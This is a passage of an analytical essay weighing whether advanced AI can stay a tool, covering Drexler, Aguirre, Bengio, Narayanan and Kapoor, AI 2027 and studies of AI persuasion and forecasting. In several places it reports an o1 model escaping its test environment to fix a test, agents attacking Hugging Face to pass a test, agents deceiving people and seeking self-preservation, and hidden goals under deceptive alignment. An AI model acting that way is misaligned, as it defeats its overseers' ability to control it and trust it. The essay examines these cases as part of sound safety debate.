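Recent products support the first of Gwern's reasons. The physicist Aguirre reported in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) that major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". McKinsey's 2026 survey found that agents were spreading at large companies. The software company that doubled its output let more changes through without human review, as Gwern would have predicted.

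But buyers have not replaced tools with agents everywhere. McKinsey found no such growth at smaller organisations, and in the Swedish breast cancer trial radiologists still made the decisions. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can delay agents, and both are common in medicine. Agents may also be less useful than their sales suggest, since little of the extra code on GitHub led to new releases. But his argument depends on buyers preferring agents, which they can do before anyone has shown a benefit.

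The second reason is harder to test. Developers now sell models that work through a problem before answering, chatbots that search the web, and coding agents that run a program, read the error message and try again. Each gets better results by doing something. A coding tool that can't run its code, for example, has to leave the errors for someone else to find. But these systems learn much of what they know by training to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world. Developers often sell one model as both a chatbot and an agent, so the products alone don't show how much of its ability depends on acting.

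*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern, but they involved systems that developers had trained and equipped to act, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if someone set out to build a tool.

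### Three later designs

Later proposals try to keep most of the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of many bounded systems used instead of one general agent. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent anyone from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it.

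| | Drexler's services | Aguirre's limits | Bengio's Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Nothing by law | Any system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Nothing by law, but the system itself would have no goals of its own |
| What people would give up | One system that does everything | Whatever only such a system could achieve, and some speed | An AI that does the work itself |
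| Who would enforce it | Nobody, as buyers would have to prefer it | Governments, with the help of chip makers and courts | Its developers, unless lawmakers require it |
| Could a user make it an agent? | Yes, by linking services | Yes, if the model is already general and capable | Yes, with a program that carries out its answers |

### Drexler's services

Suppose a hospital wants to reduce infections. Under Drexler's design, one service would find patterns in the patient records, another would propose a new cleaning schedule, and a third would check it for problems. Each would stop after delivering its result, and a manager would decide what to do. If the hospital needed something new, other services would help engineers develop it. Together the services could do as much as a general agent, but none would pursue a long-term aim.

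Drexler's proposal was partly a forecast. According to Gwern's summary, he expected narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. So far, developers have put much of their effort into general models, and a single model may translate a letter, summarise a contract and repair a program. Specialised systems remain common, but a company that already pays for a general model has less reason to buy many narrow ones.

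Drexler's design might also fail in a way that checking each service separately would miss. The agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face also had separate, bounded tasks. Services that exchange results need limits on what they can pass to each other, as well as on what each can do.

Drexler did not claim that his services would make agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds the concern that anyone who knows how to build a well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent.

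### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre sorts AI by three properties: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need a lot of management. He would keep developers from building any system that has all three at or above the level of the best humans.

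To enforce this, Aguirre would have governments:

- make companies measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI
- set hard caps on that computation, partly through security features in the chips
- hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, with protection from this liability for more limited systems
- require proof of safety in proportion to the risk, before companies build or release the most capable systems

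Aguirre considers a cap on computation practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But the danger he describes comes from a combination of abilities, which a cap on computation limits only indirectly. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a cap that kept that ability out of reach in 2026 would have to fall to an eighth of its level by 2029 to keep doing so. Regulators would also have to decide how much autonomy counts as "high". Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that autonomy lagged behind generality and intelligence, but coding agents now complete long tasks without supervision, and they are fairly general and very good at some of the work.

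Aguirre thinks that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of such systems. Scientists could still have powerful specialised tools, and he notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, used about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4. He admits that some medical advances would take longer, and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can collect the benefits later, once someone has shown how to do it safely, while they may not be able to undo a disaster. That is a good argument if the risk is as high as he believes, though patients who die before a delayed cure arrives would never benefit from it.

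In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that being more of a tool doesn't make a system inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Criminals could use Tool AI to design weapons or run scams, companies could use it to manipulate customers, and many people could lose their jobs to it. On whether society can manage these risks, he answers "a clear...maybe".

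Karnofsky's own example, a map app, shows how a tool can do harm without acting or being misused. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning, half on each of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. The trip takes everyone 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the app shows all the drivers a lane that links the two narrow stretches and takes almost no time. Each driver gains by using it, so all 4,000 end up on both narrow stretches, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either original route would now take 85 minutes. The app has only displayed routes, and every driver was free to ignore it. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation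 apps of making traffic worse.

When a tool has some autonomy, Aguirre wants a guarantee that includes a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Testing alone can't easily provide this. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, a developer would need three million runs without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

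Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, for example that a person can shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to help extend such proofs to the software around a model and perhaps to the model itself. These proofs would be valuable, but they would cover only what the programmers had managed to define, so a proof that an agent obeys a stop command wouldn't ensure that anyone notices a reason to send one.

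### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues blame present training methods for much of the danger. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they point to experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals that no human had specified, such as self-preservation. One part of their alternative system produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to track uncertainty, so that the system can report how probable an answer is. Unlike a chatbot trained on human approval, it would not be built to please the person who asked.

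A medical researcher could ask such a system how likely it is that a molecule will damage the liver, and then decide whether to test it. The system would not order the chemicals or run the experiment for her, but Bengio and his colleagues still expect it to speed up science, including research on AI safety.

They also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability of harm, and the surrounding software could block the action if the estimate is too high. This would be useful only if the estimates were very accurate. Suppose agents attempt a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail stops 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful actions and almost 10,000 harmless ones. Many users would be tempted to switch it off, just as flight crews learn to ignore a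 warning that is usually false.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The work is still at the research stage in 2026, while the largest developers continue to sell and improve agents. The design's inventors can pursue it without those developers' permission. They hope to persuade the developers to change direction, but can't force them to.

### Connecting a tool to other software

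If any of these tools gives good enough advice, a user can turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step towards a goal and carries that step out, much as developers do with language models. The program adds Karnofsky's "execute" step from outside, and it supplies a goal even when the tool is a Scientist AI, which is designed to have none.

The result might not be as good as an agent trained to act. A narrow service would be a poor basis for an agent, because a program that only predicts the shape of proteins can't plan actions. Aguirre concedes that the problem is much harder with general systems, since an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models to be deliberately weak at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would also make the tool less useful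 for legitimate purposes, because people often want to know what to do.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for such loops and block them. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't do this, and users can also remove most of the built-in safety measures. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on which powerful models companies may release publicly. Independent researchers and small firms would bear much of the burden, because they would depend on the companies that kept control.

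People noticed this weakness as soon as Karnofsky made his proposal. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of his post, several commenters replied that someone would inevitably turn tools into agents, and one compared this to the atomic bomb. Another answered that humanity doesn't build everything it can imagine, since nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb. But he accepted that such a weapon needs huge facilities and political will, while an agent would need only the know-how once computers were powerful enough. Caps on computation are meant to make the most powerful AI depend on something governments can count, as nuclear weapons depend on uranium. They would do much less to control a smaller model that someone has already downloaded and connected to a bank account.

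## The view that advanced AI differs in kind

Aguirre and Bengio oppose building general agents because they doubt that anyone, however careful, could use them safely. People who share this doubt often say that AI differs in kind from earlier technology. They may mean that AI's capability has no ceiling, so that it could surpass people at almost everything; that an AI can have goals of its own; or that it could have *moral status*, so that what happens to it matters for its own sake.

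A thing can have any of these features without the others. A chess program plays far better than any person but has no aims outside the game. A sheepdog has aims of its own but can't outwit the shepherd for long. A mouse can suffer, which many people think gives it moral status, but it is no threat to anyone. The case that AI is dangerous depends on the system having both unlimited capability and goals of its own, not on whether it feels anything.

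Moral status mainly concerns how people ought to treat AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that developers should not build AI that seems conscious. He saw no evidence that present systems are conscious, but thought developers could soon give a chatbot enough memory, personality and talk of its own feelings to convince many people that it is, and that those people would then campaign for its rights. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposing view that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. Suleyman's rule would keep people from falsely believing that AI is conscious, but if developers train every model to deny having feelings, researchers will learn nothing from its denials. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to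 demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that some campaigners want to settle the legal question in advance with a ban on legal personhood for AI, though a ban would leave the moral question open.

### The argument and its defenders

The argument that good use can't make advanced AI safe has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train an AI's behaviour instead of writing it, so they can't be sure what it will aim at.
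2. Training on long tasks produces systems that pursue goals persistently.
3. The capability of these systems will keep growing, partly because AI will do more and more of the research.
4. A capable enough system can get past the limits people place on it.
5. Therefore, people can't make advanced AI safe by using it well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend every step of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In April of the same year, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that turns the argument into a story. An American company uses each generation of its AI to help develop the next. At first, a huge workforce of AI programmers makes research only about four times faster, because experiments still take time. Later systems take over the research as well, and one of them acquires goals its developers did not intend and hides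 them. The company finds signs of this while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually wipes out humanity, while in the other it slows down and people keep control.

Few people dispute that developers train AI systems without fully understanding the result. Yudkowsky and Soares call AI "grown, not crafted", and the flattering version of GPT-4o showed that training can produce behaviour the developer didn't want. But people also breed dogs and prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and rely on experience and testing to use them safely. So training AI this way doesn't by itself make it different in kind.

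We might expect AI agents to have persistent goals because developers reward them for finishing tasks. An agent that gives up when a website is down earns less reward than one that finds another way, so training favours agents that keep trying. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this, as hundreds of agents went to great lengths to pass a test. But OpenAI had given them the test, so the attack is better evidence that agents are persistent than that they have goals of their own.

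Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any aim, so a very capable system with a goal as ordinary as making paperclips might try to secure all three, and end up taking resources that people need to live. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this well-known thought experiment by imagining a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. They argue that nobody would then put it in charge of a factory, because an AI has to do well on minor tasks before people trust it with important ones.

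That answer works for a system that fails openly, but less well for *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during testing and changes its behaviour once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a human suspect, and they can use other AI systems to detect lies. These methods will be enough only if detection keeps up with deception, and nobody has shown that it will.

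Kokotajlo and his co-authors put much less faith in outside limits. One of them, Scott Alexander, explained why in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He borrowed the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will probably protect you unless your adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Alexander thinks ordinary security measures suit today's AI but would work no better against a superintelligent one than a good password would against Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but also check their own staff's loyalty, and he thinks AI developers will have to do the equivalent through alignment.

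The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to support. Mossad already has a budget, trained officers and a state behind it, while an AI starts with whatever access its operators give it and may or may not be able to get the rest. Still, it would only have to get past the limits people were relying on, not every limit, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of their test environment.

### AI research done by AI

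Both camps expect capability to keep growing. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The five thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. When that test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a high score on a test means that AI can do the corresponding job.

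The camps disagree about what happens when AI does the research. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better still. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and any number of generations would fit within 24 months. But if training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year, which is fast but would give people a chance to examine each one.

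Alexander expects this kind of loop to begin within two to ten years. He doesn't predict a sudden jump, but he compares the change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Narayanan and Kapoor think most obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving itself. They concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself this way.

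Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one calculation used in training Gemini, Google's main model, 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. By the bottleneck formula, the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5%. Olivia Helens, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has written about 90% of its own code. We can't infer from that figure how much faster the work went, because in the GitHub study far more code led to a much smaller increase in releases.

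In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Newer agents can work for much longer, so the exact figures are outdated, but they show why short tasks may overstate how well AI agents can do research.

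In a 2026 test closer to real research, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor published the findings under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases can't establish this for AI research in general, and the "yet" is justified because later agents may succeed.

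More research may not bring proportionally more progress either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI multiplies the number of papers, it could make this worse.

AI now does a good deal of the engineering in AI research, but the evidence that it can choose good questions and judge the answers is weak. The work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. Under the bottleneck formula, progress would only double if AI did half of the research instantly, but could become 100 times faster if it did 99%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree in the joint statement that automating part of AI research would not speed it up dramatically, because something else would become the bottleneck. They expect a dramatic change only when AI can do all of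 it.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI might design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, but someone still has to make it, find patients and wait to see whether their tumours shrink. The AI also needs a laboratory's money and a regulator's permission, and being more capable wouldn't give it either one.

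In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as happening in two steps. Growing capability leads to growing power, and growing power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, with measures such as monitoring and least privilege. Since they think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, they also see many opportunities for companies, courts and regulators to step in.

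They are right to distinguish capability from power, and anyone who limits an agent's access to a bank account relies on the distinction. But the two are less separate than the reply suggests. An agent that is good at hacking can find passwords nobody gave it, and one good at persuasion can get people to act for it. People can also remove the limits. Helens points to the US military's use of AI, and to people who let AI answer their messages without reading them. Accidents can also happen before deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged after the attack on Hugging Face.

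Alexander makes a related objection about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the use of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm, and their evidence includes systems that predict crime or illness. Alexander thinks they are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast things change. In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. The scenario would change little if hospitals took twenty years to adopt AI, as long as AI companies could use their newest models for research as soon as they were ready.

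The two sides cite different figures for how much doctors use AI. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, so both figures could be correct. Neither figure measures how often the doctors followed the advice.

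Alexander also doubts that the outside world limits learning as strictly as Narayanan and Kapoor think. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he argues that the outside world alone can't explain the delay. An AI that learned as much from each hour as a teenager would need far less practice than self-driving cars have. This is a good reply for driving, but it is weaker for drug trials, where much of the delay comes from waiting for changes in patients' bodies.

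### Gradual change and superhuman ability

Helens accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow adoption but doesn't think it supports their conclusion. As she reads them, they infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technology, and therefore normal. She argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. In her view, every earlier technology complemented human thought, whereas AI imitates it and could eventually do almost any kind of work.

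Her logical point is sound. If AI took fifty years to replace human judgement in every institution, people would still have lost control at the end. But slowness still helps, because it gives people time to notice and correct problems. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice depends only on this weaker claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Helens replies that this is true by construction, because any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people using it. Her example is advanced chess, where she says the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

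Narayanan and Kapoor explain chess as a special case, in which the computer's speed is decisive. They expect few such cases outside games, because chance limits how well anyone can perform in many areas, and people are already close to that limit. Helens answers with protein structure prediction, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is good evidence that human performance can be far below what is possible, but not that people lose control to such a system, since biologists decide what to do with AlphaFold's predictions.

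The chess story is more troubling for the tool view. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that adding a person to an AI that was better than the person made the results worse on average. If that holds for important decisions, "people with the help of AI" may come to mean people who approve whatever the AI recommends. They would then have very little of the control that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to keep.

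### Large models as social technologies

Some social scientists reject the premise that large models have goals. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail. Similarly, a language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into something people can use. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote their own.

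Farrell and colleagues contrast this with intelligent agents, such as people and other animals, which perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and set new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this one day, but think that making today's models bigger won't produce one. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeat that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

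This describes the chatbots of early 2025 better than it describes current agents. A coding agent that changes its plan after a failed test is at least acting on the world and, in a limited way, revising a belief. Its developer has also trained it on the results of such actions, not only on human writing. The goal still comes from a person, as Farrell and Shalizi could reply, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a system can do damage with a goal that someone else gave it.

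The theory that AI is a social technology doesn't support the tool view either, because nobody uses a market the way they use a hammer. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that can crush people without having any intentions. They benefit societies enormously, but it took election law, deposit insurance and financial regulators to make them tolerable, and good individual habits could not have done the same.

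Large models may have similar effects. Suppose a million applicants each use a chatbot carefully to improve a cover letter, checking every fact. Each letter may be better, but if the letters all become more alike, employers will learn less from them. This can happen without any applicant making a mistake or any AI having a goal of its own. So AI could cause harm that good use can't prevent, even if Farrell and his colleagues are right that it is not an agent.

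### Two predictions from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions in April 2025 to test their claim that human performance is often near the limit. The first was that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

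Alexander sees no reason to place the limit of forecasting accuracy at the human level. Forecasts improved when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, and again when others found better ways to combine their forecasts. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never considered the limit fixed. They argue that better polls make better forecasts possible for everyone, but that the calculations are simple enough for a trained team to do nearly as well as any machine with the same data.

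Results so far have not contradicted the prediction about forecasting. Helens cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with people on the same questions. The models have overtaken the median member of the public but are still about 20% behind superforecasters. The institute extrapolates that they will match superforecasters by the middle of 2027. In a public tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth, ahead of most human entrants but behind the best.

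Helens says such results are already falsifying the prediction, but the public are not trained forecasters. Even matching superforecasters wouldn't falsify it, since the prediction is that AI won't do meaningfully better. The institute's questions cover economic data and share prices as well as politics. If models catch up in 2027 and then stop improving, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a limit, but if they keep improving at the same rate, the prediction will fail soon afterwards.

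*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) put the persuasion prediction to a much harder test. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

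| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best 10% or so from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

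The last row explains most of the AI's advantage. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead disappeared. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

None of this strictly meets the terms of the prediction. Most of the experiments measured opinions, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The donations cost people money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that giving to charity is a weak test, because people often do it voluntarily. The persuaders also worked alone, not in teams. Researchers could run a stricter test by paying participants to stick to a choice and having an AI or a trained team try to talk them out of it.

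But the study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that limits on human speed were irrelevant in most areas, and persuasion was one of their two main examples of a task where people are already near the limit of what's possible. In text conversations, speed turned out to matter a lot. They did wonder how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience, and they could count slow typing as one. But slow typing wouldn't be a minor weakness in practice, because a campaign that uses AI to talk to voters has no reason to slow the AI down.

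Helens's own evidence on persuasion is less convincing. She cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in debates when it had personal information about its opponents. She also cites suicides linked to chatbots. But the experiment measured only opinions, and the suicide cases don't compare chatbots with trained people.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, the best general policy is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, stronger defences against cyberattacks and support for a free press. They also want competition between developers, several regulators instead of one, and powerful models that anyone can download.

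People who expect superintelligence tend to favour restricting who can build the most capable AI, or banning it altogether. Aguirre wants caps on computation, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation and think most of them do harm. They argue that enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that if only a few companies built models, a flaw in one model could affect everyone who used it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

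Some policies would help whichever view is right, and others would help in one case and do harm in the other:

| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If uncontrollable superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Helps | Helps, but may not be enough |
| Public release of powerful models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Lets anyone build a dangerous system |
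| Licences or caps on computation | Concentrate power in a few companies | Buy time and make developers easier to watch |

One way to choose between them is to multiply the probability of a disaster by its cost. Suppose a licensing system would cost £10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost £10 trillion. The system would be worth having if the risk was above 0.2%, so people who put the risk at 10% will disagree about licensing with people who put it at 0.01%.

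Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method because the estimates vary widely and have no sound basis. There are no past cases to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They also think it is wrong for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

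Alexander answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, in one case by a factor of ten, and governments still prepare for it. He compares the objection to early 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic was only a projection. The analogy supports taking easy precautions early, but it doesn't show which burdensome ones to take. Helens goes further and argues that the possible harm is great enough to outweigh a low probability. Taken literally, that argument would justify almost any restriction, including one that made the disaster more likely.

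A stronger argument for caution is that some of these choices are hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue competition and open models cautiously, while staying ready to change course. A government can repeal a licensing law, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. However, companies that have grown powerful under such a law may use their influence to keep it.

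People who disagree about what AI is can still agree on policy. Helens thinks AI is nothing like a normal technology, yet she says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. She fears that slowing down would leave the West less able to defend itself against rivals that did not.

In the joint statement, the two camps also agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. They agree that things would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its development was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet none of the five would be very surprised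 if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

They also agree that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may make sense to hand over important decisions one day, if the systems have first been rigorously proven safe. They expect outside controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can keep working.

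Both camps want independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who can understand the results. They particularly worry that a company might automate its research and rapidly improve its AI in secret. They want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents, so that people outside the company can respond.
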